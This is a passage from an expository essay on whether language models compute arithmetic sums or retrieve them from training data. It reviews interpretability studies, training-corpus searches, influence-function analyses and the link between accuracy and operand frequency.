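# Do language models compute sums or retrieve them? The evidence from data, behaviour and causal experiments

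## What it means to compute a sum or to retrieve it

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how the text continues. Given "36 + 59 =", almost any recent model continues with 95. We can learn little from the correct answer about how the network arrived at it. The training text may have contained this sum, in which case the network only has to reproduce it, or the network may have learned a way of adding that also works for pairs of numbers it never saw in training. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) point out in *How much do language models memorize?* that a model can give the answer to an addition without having seen the equation before, so the output alone doesn't prove memorisation.

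The operands are the numbers being added, here 36 and 59. A model retrieves the sum if it produces the answer from something stored for that particular pair of operands. It computes the sum if it produces the answer with parts that serve many different pairs, including pairs absent from the training text. The difference matters because memorisation can be enough for a limited set of problems, but only computation works on new ones.

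### How a language model arrives at an answer

A model works on tokens, which are chunks of text produced by a fixed preliminary step. In Llama3-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), every whole number from 0 to 1,000 is one token, so "36 + 59 =" is four tokens. Longer numbers take several tokens. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) describes how the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-5 splits a row of digits into groups of three from the left, with any remaining one or two digits in a final group. It splits 12345 into 123 and 45, so the tokens don't match the columns a pupil would line up.

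Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Developers run the network on an enormous body of text and gradually adjust its parameters to raise the probability of each token that came next. Morris and colleagues cite a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. Wherever "36 + 59 = 95" occurred in such text, the adjustment raised the probability of 95 after the four tokens before it, without favouring any particular method of producing the answer.

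Nearly all current language models are a type of network called a transformer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the parts of a transformer in detail. Each token first becomes a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which then goes through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). Each layer adds its result to the vector rather than replacing it. The running total at each token's position is called the residual stream, and it carries each layer's results to later layers. Within a layer, attention heads move information from one token's position to another. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work on one position at a time. Each of their neurons responds to some pattern in the residual stream and adds its own fixed vector, scaled by how active the neuron is. After the last layer, a step called unembedding turns the vector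 at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

The model has to produce the sum of 36 and 59 at the equals sign, where the vector initially contains no information about either number, so attention heads have to copy the operands there. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) traced this process in several models by activation patching, which replaces an internal activation with the one recorded on another prompt. A few heads copy the operands, and MLP layers in roughly the second half of Llama3-8B then raise the score of the right answer.

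A forward pass is one run through all of a model's layers. It produces one token, which is enough to answer 36 + 59. A model can also write "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1" before it answers. Each token of that working takes another pass, and each later pass has the earlier text in its input, so the network no longer has to hold the carry internally. Some systems use external code to do the addition. In tests by Bie and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution usually added the numbers by running a short Python script. The dispute about retrieval is mainly about the single pass, where there is no working to inspect.

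### Three accounts and what they predict

The network may store an entry for each pair of operands, like a printed addition table. It would then retrieve 95 for 36 + 59, but that entry would not help it with 36 + 58.

A model may instead hold a collection of heuristics, partial rules that each apply to a class of operand pairs and favour a set of possible answers. For 36 + 59, one rule might favour every answer ending in 5 because one operand ends in 6 and the other in 9. Another might favour everything from 90 to 99 because the operands are somewhere near 36 and 59. Only 95 is favoured by both. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and argue that the models they examined add this way, with individual neurons as the rules.

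The network can instead carry out a general procedure, such as the long addition taught in school. In long addition, we line up the numbers, add each column from right to left, and carry a 1 whenever a column comes to more than 9. To add 36 and 59, we add 6 and 9 to get 15, write 5 and carry 1, then add 3, 5 and the carried 1 to get 9, which gives 95. The network may use a different procedure, as long as the same few steps work for every pair of numbers.

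| | Pairs never seen in training | Rare operands | Longer numbers | Damage to one part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored entries | Wrong, or a guess from a similar entry | Much worse, as few of their sums occur in text | Wrong wherever the text did not cover the pair | Particular sums vanish, their neighbours survive |
| Heuristics | Often right, wrong where the rules give weak support | Somewhat worse | Right only as far as the rules reach | Accuracy drops on a class of sums, seldom to zero |
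| General procedure | Right | No worse | Right, apart from slips | The same kind of mistake across all sums, such as lost carries |

The column on unseen pairs separates stored entries from the rest most sharply, but only if somebody can establish that a pair was unseen, which is hard with 15 trillion tokens of training text. Rare operands are a weaker test because accuracy could depend on frequency even if the network adds by a general procedure. The procedure needs the digits of its operands, and the network may represent the token 847 badly if it was rare in training. The effects of damage are ambiguous too, because a network could keep the same entry in several places or have a spare copy of a step in its procedure.

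Longer numbers complicate the question, because a procedure that makes occasional errors also becomes less accurate with length. Bie and colleagues asked for sums of numbers with 1 to 100 digits, with a hundred problems per length, and every model they tested without code execution fell well below 100 percent. Two kinds of error made up 87.9 percent of the mistakes by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9 percent of those by GPT-5 and 92.4 percent of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Either the answer began as if one operand had been shifted a few places, or a carry went wrong where a column came to exactly 9 or 10. The carrying errors were largely independent of one another. If each column that comes to 9 or 10 goes wrong with probability p, a sum with n such columns is correct with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 61 percent when p is 1 percent and n is 50.

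Stored entries for whole sums would not produce errors of this sort, but heuristics might, because a rule that roughly estimates whether a carry is due will fail specifically in borderline cases. A hundred-digit answer takes many forward passes, so these results are weak evidence about what happens within a single pass.

### How large a full table would have to be

There are 90 two-digit numbers, from 10 to 99, so they form 90 × 90 = 8,100 ordered pairs, counting 36 + 59 and 59 + 36 separately. A table with one entry for each pair regardless of order would need 4,095 entries. Three-digit numbers form 900 × 900 = 810,000 ordered pairs, and each further digit in both numbers multiplies the count by 100.

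To compare the table with a network's capacity, we need the table's size in bits. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) uses the standard worst-case formula, in which a table of n entries, each with V possible answers, takes n × log₂V bits. Sums of two-digit numbers run from 20 to 198, which makes 179 possible answers, or about 7.5 bits per entry and 61,000 bits in all. Morris and colleagues trained GPT-style models on random strings, which have no regularity to learn, and found that the models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares this with a lower estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, which Allen-Zhu and Li obtained with synthetic facts.

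| Digits per operand | Ordered pairs | Bits for the full table | Parameters needed at 3.6 bits each | Parameters needed at 2 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8,100 | 61 thousand | 17 thousand | 30 thousand |
| 3 | 810,000 | 8.8 million | 2.4 million | 4.4 million |
| 4 | 81 million | 1.1 billion | 320 million | 570 million |
| 5 | 8.1 billion | 141 billion | 39 billion | 71 billion |
| 6 | 810 billion | 17 trillion | 4.7 trillion | 8.4 trillion |

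A model with 8 billion parameters could store the whole table of two-digit sums in a few millionths of its capacity, and the three-digit table in about a twentieth of one percent. The four-digit table would take up 4 to 7 percent, which is hard to believe when the model has everything else to store as well. The five-digit table would need five to nine models of that size. The training text is also too small to contain every seven-digit sum. There are 81 trillion pairs of seven-digit numbers, so 15 trillion tokens of text couldn't cover them even if every token were a complete sum.

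These figures treat the answers as random, which they are not. A store could be smaller, but only by exploiting what different sums have in common, and to that extent it would already be computing.

So a network could well store a full table for sums like 36 + 59, but Song and Ye have evidence that a network with room for a table may not learn one. They trained small two-layer transformers on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around at a prime as hours do on a clock, using half of all pairs for training and half for testing. By their formula, the training answers for the prime 113 contain about 43,000 bits, close to the figure for the two-digit addition table. Some of their networks had more capacity than they needed to memorise the training answers, yet got the test pairs right as soon as they got the training pairs right. Larger networks memorised first and generalised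 later, a pattern known as grokking. Song and Ye's explanation is that memorising speeds up more steeply with size than generalising does, so beyond some size it tends to happen first. Pretrained language models are vastly larger, but sums are also a tiny part of their training, so it would be rash to infer from two-layer networks which happens first in them.

### The objection that every finite function is a table

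A finite table can list every sum of two whole numbers up to 1,000. A network that performs long addition flawlessly and a network that stores every answer would both reproduce that table, so the dispute must be about how a network produces its answers.

*Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities* (2025) takes the objection to its conclusion. It formally defines memorising arithmetic as solving all problems up to a given length, which transformers can do. Only success on problems of unlimited length would show that a transformer simulates an algorithm. This standard seems too strict, because a pocket calculator also fails it, having a display of fixed width, and nobody thinks a calculator looks up its answers.

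Saul Kripke raised an older, philosophical form of the worry. Any finite record of past sums is consistent with addition, but also with a function that matches addition on those sums and differs from it on larger numbers. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) applies this challenge to language models. In its experiments, even when the network's internal representation of numbers improved, exact accuracy still collapsed as the number of digits increased. According to the paper, however, a test with longer numbers checks both whether the model can represent the longer numeral and whether it can apply the procedure to it.

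The objection shows that a list of answers cannot establish whether a network computes sums or retrieves them if a table could cover every case on the list. But two networks with identical answers can differ in how many sums each of their parts serves, which we can count. An entry for 36 and 59 serves one of the 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers. A rule for a first operand ending in 6 and a second ending in 9 serves 81. A part that registers whether the units column produces a carry serves all 8,100, although a carry occurs in only 3,645. Retrieval and computation are then the ends of a scale, and the useful question is where a given network falls on it.

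Measures of memorisation based only on a model's output probabilities do not help distinguish computing a sum from retrieving it. Morris and colleagues define unintended memorisation as the information a model holds about an item beyond what a good model of the underlying process would already supply. A good model of the process behind "36 + 59 = 95" can add, so it would already supply the 95. The answer therefore adds almost nothing to measured unintended memorisation, even in a network that has stored it.

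Computing and retrieving can also work together, as they do in school arithmetic. A pupil who adds 36 and 59 column by column remembers that 6 + 9 is 15 rather than working it out. Long addition repeatedly uses a memorized table of a hundred one-digit sums, from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9.

### An early statement of the problem

Zaremba and Sutskever (2014), in *Learning to Execute*, encountered this mixture before transformers existed. They trained an LSTM, an older kind of network that takes in text one character at a time, to predict the output of short computer programs, and also tested it on plain addition. With about 2.5 million parameters, it reached 99 percent accuracy on sums of two nine-digit numbers. This score somewhat overstates the network's ability, because they gave it the correct earlier digits when it predicted each digit of the answer, and they expected lower accuracy without that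 help.

There are about 10¹⁸ such sums, and Zaremba and Sutskever kept the test problems separate from the training problems, so their model could not have answered by looking up whole sums. They recognised that it could still have looked up pieces. A network could add each column separately and ignore the carries, which gives the right answer when there are no carries but turns 36 + 59 into 85. It could also memorise all sums of two-digit numbers, split longer numbers into two-digit blocks and ignore carries between blocks. Just under half of four-digit sums carry from one block to the next, so this shortcut would get about half of them entirely right, and a larger share of the individual digits. Zaremba and Sutskever wrote, "We do not know how heavily our model relies on memorization," and proposed testing it on data very different from the training data. In their own experiments, the test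 and training data followed the same distribution.

An obvious test is to give a model longer numbers than it was trained on. *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (2015) reported that a new design, the Neural GPU, learned to multiply binary numbers and still did so perfectly on numbers far longer than those in training, up to the roughly 2,000 bits that the implementation could handle. An LSTM tested for comparison generalised only to length 25, on the easier task of addition. *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (Price, 2016) reported that a Neural GPU with near-perfect results on decimal multiplication of up to 100 digits could get 2 × 2 right but fail on the same product when each 2 had a long row of zeros in front of it. A test built from randomly chosen long numbers would have missed this fault, because such numbers almost never look like that.

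## Searching the training text for the test problems

A model can only retrieve a sum that occurred in its training, so the most direct check is to look for it there. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) did this for GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion parameters, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They searched its training text for 2,000 additions and 2,000 subtractions of random whole numbers below 1,000. An addition counted as found if it appeared in the form "347 + 285 =" or "347 plus 285". The search found 17 additions and 2 subtractions.

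When the prompt began with solved examples, GPT-3 answered 80.2 percent of the additions and 94.2 percent of the subtractions correctly. Brown and colleagues therefore argued that the model could have memorised only a trivial fraction of its correct answers.

The 17 hits in a sample of 2,000 problems suggest that the two forms covered about 8,500 of the million ordered pairs of numbers below 1,000, give or take a few thousand. Also counting sums in reversed order could at most double that share, to 1.7 percent. Other ways of writing sums would have had to cover nearly fifty times as many pairs as that to explain GPT-3's score on addition.

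Retrieval also makes it hard to explain how GPT-3's accuracy differed between tasks. The search found fewer subtractions than additions, yet GPT-3 was better at subtraction. However, an exact search may miss more subtractions, because writers use several different characters as a minus sign. Numbers below 10,000 form a hundred times as many pairs as numbers below 1,000, so any text should contain a much smaller share of them, but GPT-3 still got about a quarter of the additions in this larger range right.

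The search covered only the three-digit problems, so its results don't extend to sums like 36 + 59. GPT-3 got every two-digit addition in its test right, but there are only 10,000 ordered pairs of whole numbers below 100, few enough that it could have memorized the answers.

Brown and colleagues also noted that GPT-3's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which suggested to them that it was attempting the calculation. But a model that looked up the wrong entry could give the same wrong answer. If we forget to carry from the units column, 347 + 285 comes to 622 instead of 632, and 622 is also the correct sum of 347 and 275. To tell the two explanations apart, we would have to count how many answers were too large and how many too small, in sums with and without a carry. A lost carry always makes the answer too small, and it can only happen where a carry was due. Answers taken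 from neighbouring entries should be 10 too large about as often as 10 too small, whether or not the sum has a carry. Without such a count, the carrying errors are only suggestive evidence of calculation.

In at least one case, GPT-3 seems to have retrieved the answer to a different sum. *Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning* (2021) reports that it correctly gave 99999999 for 12345678 + 87654321, then gave the same answer for 12345678 + 8765432, when the correct answer is 21111110. The paper suggests that the first sum may be common on the internet and that the model may have remembered it. It offers the same explanation for sums below 1,000, but that is hard to reconcile with a search that found fewer than one in a hundred of them. This pair of prompts suggests that GPT-3 could retrieve a famous sum, but it doesn't show what the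 model did with ordinary ones.

### What an exact search can miss

A search for "36 + 59 =" would miss many other forms in which a model could learn the sum from its training text. An addition table has 95 where the row for 36 meets the column for 59, with no plus or equals sign nearby. A shop receipt may list 36, 59 and a total of 95. Other texts have "36+59=95" without spaces, "thirty-six plus fifty-nine", or the two numbers one above the other.

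A search can easily miss a problem that is in the training text. The training set in *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) contains 90,000 arithmetic problems with numbers of up to three digits, phrased as questions in ordinary language, with some numbers in digits and others in words. It counts a + b and b + a as the same problem, so it includes only one of them. Anyone searching for the other order, or for digits where the question has words, would wrongly conclude that the sum was absent.

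Researchers have measured a similar weakness in computer code. *OLMoTrace* (2025) introduced a tool that links a model's output to word-for-word matches in its full training data. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on code with renamed variables. Each new name broke the match into short fragments that many documents share. On passages longer than 15 tokens, the tool scored 29.7 to 45.3 points below a competing method on a measure of how high each method ranked the true source.

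A match is also ambiguous. The strings in the GPT-3 search stop before the answer, so some of the 17 matches may come from worksheets with a blank after the equals sign. Even if the text included the answer, the model may have learned only what that sum has in common with others. We could compare accuracy on matched and unmatched problems, but 17 matches are very few, and the sums people often write down are probably easier, with small or round numbers. In *Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning*, models trained on 1,920 additions reached 68 percent accuracy, and overlap between test and training problems did not affect their accuracy.

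### Counting sums in open corpora

Outsiders can't repeat the GPT-3 search because OpenAI has not released the training text. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes a search engine that counts how often any sequence of tokens occurs in a public corpus. It uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there. All the positions where "36 + 59 =" starts therefore form one block in the list, like the Smiths in a telephone directory. The engine finds each end of the block by repeatedly halving the list, and the length of the block is the count. Even with 1.4 trillion positions, finding each end takes only about forty halvings.

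The index for a corpus of that size took about two days to build on one machine with 128 processor cores and used 10 terabytes of disk space. A count then takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. At that speed, we could count all 8,100 two-digit sums, written in one format, in under three minutes, and all 810,000 three-digit sums in about four and a half hours. Liu and colleagues indexed four corpora with a total of 5 trillion tokens. The largest, Dolma, has 3 trillion tokens and was made to train OLMo, a family of open models from the research institute Ai2.

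The engine searches for exact sequences of tokens instead of characters. Different spacing can produce different tokens, so each variant needs its own query. If the tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, a query for "36 + 59 =" also counts "136 + 59 =", a different sum.

Nobody appears to have published a count of the sums in OLMo's pretraining text, although the tools to do it have existed since 2024. The closest work is *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026), which searched the data from Olmo 3's later training stages and found most of the two-digit test equations but almost none with four or six digits. Researchers can also avoid the search by planting new tasks in the training text at a known frequency, as *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) did with OLMo models.

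### Generated arithmetic in later training

Training text from outside the web can also contain sums. After pretraining, Ai2 trains its models in a shorter stage called mid-training, on text selected for quality and for particular skills. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), its report on the OLMo 2 models, this text included 11 million tokens of generated problems such as "77 * 14 = 1078", together with a variety of prompts. The developers wanted to improve raw calculation, and report that the problems dramatically reduced mistakes in individual steps of the model's written working. The improvement could come from more stored answers or from more practice with a general method.

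If a problem with its prompt takes about 20 tokens, 11 million tokens can hold about 550,000 problems. That is enough to include every pair of two-digit operands about 17 times under each of the four operations, but not enough to include every three-digit addition once.

Ai2 reused the mathematics collection from OLMo 2's mid-training in Olmo 3. The composition table in *Olmo 3* (2025) lists the collection at 10.7 billion tokens, or 10.7 percent of the new mid-training mix.

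A search of the pretraining text alone would therefore undercount the sums in these models' training data. The undercount hardly matters for two-digit sums, because we should assume that nearly all of them appear in the data anyway. It matters more for three-digit sums, where a few hundred thousand generated problems could fill large gaps and make the coverage fairly complete. The developers of closed models seldom publish their training mixes, so a count in public web text gives at best a lower bound for those models.

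### Tracing an answer to its documents

A string search can establish that a document was in the training data, but not that it affected the answer. To find out, we would have to remove the document, train the model again and compare the two models, which is unaffordable for millions of documents. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, estimated the effect with influence functions, a technique from statistics. The estimate for a document x is

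influence(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, f for the log-probability of the model's response, and L for the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the document. The gradient ∇L determines the direction in which the document pushes the parameters, and ∇f determines whether a push in that direction makes the response more likely. H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the slope of the overall training loss changes as the parameters move. It is too large to compute for a model with billions of parameters, so Ruis and colleagues used an approximation that covers only the MLP layers.

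The researchers scored 5 million pretraining documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, for two Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 mathematical ones. For the smaller model, 20 of the mathematical questions were two-step calculations such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the other 20 asked for the slope of a line. The larger model's mathematical questions asked for the slope of a line or the solution of a linear equation. The models wrote out their steps before answering, so the study doesn't cover answers produced in a single forward pass.

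Ruis and colleagues then looked for the answers in the 500 most influential documents for each question, the top 0.01 percent. They found the answer to 55 percent of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30 percent for the larger one. They found answers to mathematical questions only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger, even when they counted answers whose steps were spread across separate documents. Relevant calculations did exist outside the top 500 documents, where a search of part of the sample found the answer to at least one step for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions.

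A document that influenced a model's answer to one mathematical question also tended to influence its answers to questions of the same type with different numbers. Most factual questions had no such overlap. For questions about slopes, the influential documents often contained the formula or a program that applies it. Ruis and colleagues concluded that the models draw on procedures learned from many documents, which is unlike retrieval.

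This conclusion is more convincing for the slope formula than for a step like 7 − 4 = 3. The score covers the whole response, including phrases such as "First, let's evaluate the expression", and the numbers 3 and 21 are only a few of its tokens. A document can rank high because it sets out a calculation in a similar way, and Ruis and colleagues found that the format of the steps explained some of the correlation. A model could follow a general procedure and still retrieve the result of each step, as a pupil recalls one-digit sums while working through a longer calculation.

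Very common facts are also hard to trace. So many documents must contain 7 − 4 = 3 that removing one would make hardly any difference, even to a model that had stored the fact. Each document should therefore have little influence whether the model computes the answer or retrieves it. This can't be the whole explanation, because the answers to better-known factual questions did turn up. Ruis and colleagues found answers less often for the larger model, which they attribute to its questions being more obscure.

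They also consider the opposite possibility, that the models rely on rare documents their sample missed. They find this implausible for subtraction and multiplication of small numbers, and I think they are right.

 

A more serious gap is that Ruis and colleagues did not score the fine-tuning data. Olmo 3's later training stages, for example, contain many two-digit equations.

Small models are practical to retrain, so researchers can use them to check influence scores. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained models with 86 and 152 million parameters on equal parts of web text and generated arithmetic. Their method, MAGIC, tracks the effect of each block of text through the training steps. Over a whole training run of the smaller model, the scores hardly predicted what happened when they removed text and retrained, with rank correlations of 0.17 and 0.22. Over 100 steps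 of the larger model's training, the correlations were between 0.86 and 0.99. The ranking of individual blocks changed with other random seeds or settings, but the kinds of text that mattered most stayed the same. MAGIC differs from the method that Ruis and colleagues used, so its failures need not apply to theirs. Still, the result is a reason to trust their findings about kinds of documents more than their exact lists of the top 500.

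Lee and colleagues also removed whole kinds of text from the training data, including worked examples and bare equations such as "88 * 2 = 176". They resumed training the larger model from a point where it had just begun to solve problems that required an addition followed by a multiplication, an order that never occurred in training. It solved 148 of 200 such problems when they removed random text, 126 when they removed the bare equations, and 0 when they removed the worked examples. The bare equations helped, but the model could mostly do without them. However, the text that remained without them still contained many sums within its worked solutions. The worked examples also had the same format as the test, so the model may have needed them partly to learn how to lay out an answer.

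### Remembering a problem and remembering a sum

Many disputes about contamination concern word problems, especially those in GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics. A model that has seen a test problem with its solution can repeat the final number without doing any mathematics. Brown and colleagues checked the benchmarks in the GPT-3 paper by flagging test examples that shared a run of 13 words with the training text, or that appeared there in full if they were shorter than 13 words. Ruis and colleagues point out that such a filter misses paraphrases, which can still raise scores. It can also miss a training problem that differs from the test problem only in its numbers.

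Benchmark designers have made new versions of GSM8K that can show whether a model has memorised particular problems. GSM1k consists of newly written problems in the same style, while GSM-Symbolic turns GSM8K problems into templates and fills in other numbers. Neither was designed to show whether a model has memorised sums.

Suppose a problem in the training text gives Ana 36 stickers and then 59 more. A model that remembers the problem can answer 95 without adding. If we change 36 to 38 and the model answers 97, it has not repeated the old answer, but it may still have retrieved 38 + 59 = 97 from a stored table. If it answers incorrectly, it may have misread the story, chosen the wrong operation or added incorrectly. Changing the numbers tests for retrieval of the sum only if the new sum is absent from the training data, but a sum of two-digit numbers almost certainly appears there.

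*The Readout Shortcut* (2026) shuffled the steps in small models' written working and measured how much of their performance they retained. To rule out memorised problems as the explanation, it also ran the test on GSM-Symbolic. There, a Qwen model retained 73 percent of its performance and a Llama model 81 percent, close to the 68 and 83 percent on GSM8K. The paper attributes this to the models largely copying their final answer from a number in a particular position in the working. This copying involves no addition, and unfamiliar numbers made little difference to it.

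Developers now also train models on problems with changed numbers. The mid-training data for OLMo 2 included 7,924 problems made from GSM8K's training set by replacing every number in the question and the answer, to teach the model to extract the calculation from the story and ignore irrelevant details. A model trained this way has already practised the kind of test that puts new numbers in a familiar problem.

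The accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on GSM8K rose from 24.1 to 67.5 percent during mid-training. A smaller experiment in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* suggests that much of such a gain can come from something other than the sums in the training data. The developers took a large set of generated word problems with solutions in Python code and added the calculated value to each line. They trained one copy of the model on this version and another on the same problems and values after a language model had rewritten them in ordinary language. On 200 GSM8K questions, the original model scored 28.5 percent, the copy trained on code 25.0 percent and the copy trained on the rewritten solutions 65.5 percent. The second training run used about twice as many tokens, but doubling the rewritten data again added only 4.5 points, so the extra tokens probably do not explain the 40-point gap.

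## Accuracy and how often the operands appear in training text

Single numbers are much easier to count than whole equations, and the counts allow an indirect test. A model that retrieves its answers should do better with numbers that are common in its training text, while one that computes should, at first sight, do equally well with rare ones. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, ran this test on GPT-J-6B (6 billion parameters) and two smaller GPT-Neo models (1.3 and 2.7 billion). The counts came from the models' own training corpus, the Pile, about 800 gigabytes of English text that the research group EleutherAI had released.

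### Measuring the gap

Razeghi and colleagues used prompts such as "Q: What is 23 times 18? A:", with "plus" replacing "times" for addition, and usually put a few solved examples before the question. Each operation had 5,000 problems, with a first operand below 100 and a second from 1 to 50. They averaged the results over five random choices of solved examples. They also counted how often the first operand occurs in the Pile, how often it occurs within five words of the second operand, and how often it occurs within five words of the answer.

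The frequency gap compares the two ends of such a ranking. For the first operand, we take each number, such as 23, and average the model's accuracy over all the second operands. We then rank the numbers by how often they occur in the corpus and calculate

gap = Acc(most frequent 10%) − Acc(least frequent 10%)

where Acc is the average accuracy in that tenth. With a hundred first operands, this is the accuracy for the ten commonest numbers minus the accuracy for the ten rarest. When we rank pairs instead, there are 5,000 of them and each tenth contains 500.

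With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J had these results:

| | Accuracy (%) | Gap by first operand (points) | Gap by both operands (points) | Gap by first operand and answer (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 35.9 | 77.6 | 79.3 | 89.9 |
| Addition | 88.2 | 16.8 | 21.7 | 21.9 |

A gap of 77.6 points means that GPT-J got at least 77.6 percent of the products right with the most common first operands and at most 22.4 percent with the rarest. Accuracy varied much less for addition. If GPT-J did at least as well with the most common operands as its average of 88.2 percent, it got between 71 and 83 percent of the sums right with the rarest. The rarest operands are rare only relative to the others, since even they appear in the Pile on the order of millions of times.

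Accuracy can differ a lot between neighbouring numbers. GPT-J's accuracy was more than 20 points higher when multiplying by 24 than by 23, and 24 appears more often in the training text.

Razeghi and colleagues argue that a model with proper arithmetic skills should answer equally well however common the operands are. They also argue that if accuracy depends on something as simple as how often a single number appears, searching the training text for exact equations is not enough to rule out an effect of the training data. They therefore object to the argument that GPT-3 could not have memorised its sums because so few of them turned up in its training text.

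That objection is fair, but the counts don't show that GPT-J stored any products. Most occurrences of 23 in ordinary text are presumably dates, ages, prices and the like, and even a pair can be counted without 23, 18 and 414 all appearing together. The gaps show that GPT-J did better with numbers that appeared more often in its training text. Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim and allow that other differences between the numbers may be responsible.

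### The gap across model sizes and training

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, followed the effect through training. Pythia is a suite of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, which all read the same text in the same order, and the developers saved 154 copies of each along the way. For each saved copy that they tested, they counted only the numbers in the text it had seen so far. Their multiplication problems had nearly the same operands as those given to GPT-J. These are the gaps by first operand, in points, with four solved examples in the prompt:

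| Training step | Tokens seen | 160 million parameters | 1 billion | 2.8 billion | 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 27 billion | 2.8 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| 39,000 | 82 billion | 7.0 | 11.8 | 33.6 | 29.0 |
| 65,000 | 136 billion | 4.0 | 12.8 | 34.4 | 47.0 |
| 91,000 | 191 billion | 11.2 | 11.0 | 46.4 | 58.0 |
| 117,000 | 245 billion | 4.0 | 11.0 | 66.6 | 72.4 |
| 143,000 | 300 billion | 8.6 | 12.8 | 66.0 | 75.6 |

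The gap widened greatly in the two larger models and stayed small in the others. Biderman and colleagues describe a sudden change after step 65,000 in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters. The change looks more gradual in their figures, where the two larger models already had gaps of 29 to 38 points at step 39,000 with four or sixteen examples.

At any given training step, each number had appeared equally often in every model's training data, so frequency alone can't explain why the accuracy gap between common and rare numbers differs across models. Biderman and colleagues found that models below 1 billion parameters did poorly at multiplication even late in training. A model that gets hardly any products right can't do much worse on rare numbers, so these models' small gaps aren't evidence that they compute the answers.

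The widening also fits both accounts. A model that stores products would store the common ones first, and a model that is learning a procedure may first become reliable with easy numbers, which tend to be common. The saved copies would allow a sharper comparison, because by the end of training each number had occurred about eleven times as often as at step 13,000. If accuracy depended only on how often a number had appeared in training, accuracy on a number at the end should be about the same as accuracy at step 13,000 on a number eleven times as common. If it were much higher, the model would have learned something in the meantime that helps with many numbers.

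The gap also depends heavily on the prompt. For the finished model with 2.8 billion parameters, it was 4.0 points without solved examples and 66.0 points with four. GPT-J shows a related effect when "#" replaces "plus" in the prompt, so that the model has to infer the operation from the examples. With sixteen examples, this change lowered its accuracy on addition from 88.6 to 26.2 percent and widened the gap by first operand from 16.4 to 38.5 points, although the sums and operands were the same. Some of the gap must therefore come from how well the model recognises the task with particular numbers, before it computes or retrieves anything.

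### Easy numbers and badly represented numbers

Numbers that are common in training text are often easy to calculate with. According to *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), small integers, round numbers and common dates dominate the numbers there. The ten most common first operands below 100 probably include several numbers like 1, 2, 5 and 10. Multiplying by 10, for example, only adds a zero.

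A faulty procedure could produce a large gap in accuracy simply because some products take more steps than others. Suppose a network gets each elementary step of a multiplication right 80 percent of the time, independently of the numbers involved. If an easy product takes one step and a hard one takes eight, the network gets 80 percent of the easy products right and 0.8⁸, or about 17 percent, of the hard ones. The gap is 63 points, although the network has stored no products of two-digit numbers and the frequency of the operands has no effect on its accuracy.

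This problem affects the counts of pairs more than the counts of single numbers. Each first operand is combined with the same fifty second operands, but the most common pairs probably also have small second operands and small answers. The rise from 77.6 to 89.9 points is therefore not evidence that GPT-J stored particular products.

Size doesn't explain the difference in accuracy between 24 and 23. By the school method, 24 is slightly harder, because multiplying by 4 produces a carry for seven of the ten digits and multiplying by 3 does so for six. A model that relies on heuristics might still be more accurate with 24, because its multiples are all even and so have five possible last digits instead of ten. Also, 24 and 23 are only one pair of neighbouring numbers, picked as an illustration.

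A network may also represent rare numbers badly, which would harm computation as much as retrieval. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on multiplying three-digit numbers. It got 46 percent of the products right when the operands were in digits, but 17 percent when they were in words with alternating capitals, like "tWo HuNdReD". The products were the same, so the 29-point drop came from the unfamiliar spelling.

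Razeghi and colleagues tried to avoid this by choosing operands from the 200 most frequent numbers, which they expected the models to represent reliably. GPT-J's addition results suggest that they mostly succeeded. Both tasks used the same first operands, and on the assumption made above, GPT-J got at least 71 percent of the sums right even with the rarest of them. It therefore can't have represented those operands badly very often, yet it got at least 77.6 percent of their products wrong. Bad representation could explain much of the gap in addition, but it explains the gap in multiplication only if multiplying requires details of a number that adding doesn't.

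### Likely answers and familiar tasks

McCoy and colleagues make a broader argument about frequency. Language models learn to predict text, so they should do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even if the question has only one correct answer. By Bayes' rule,

P(answer | question) ∝ P(question | answer) × P(answer)

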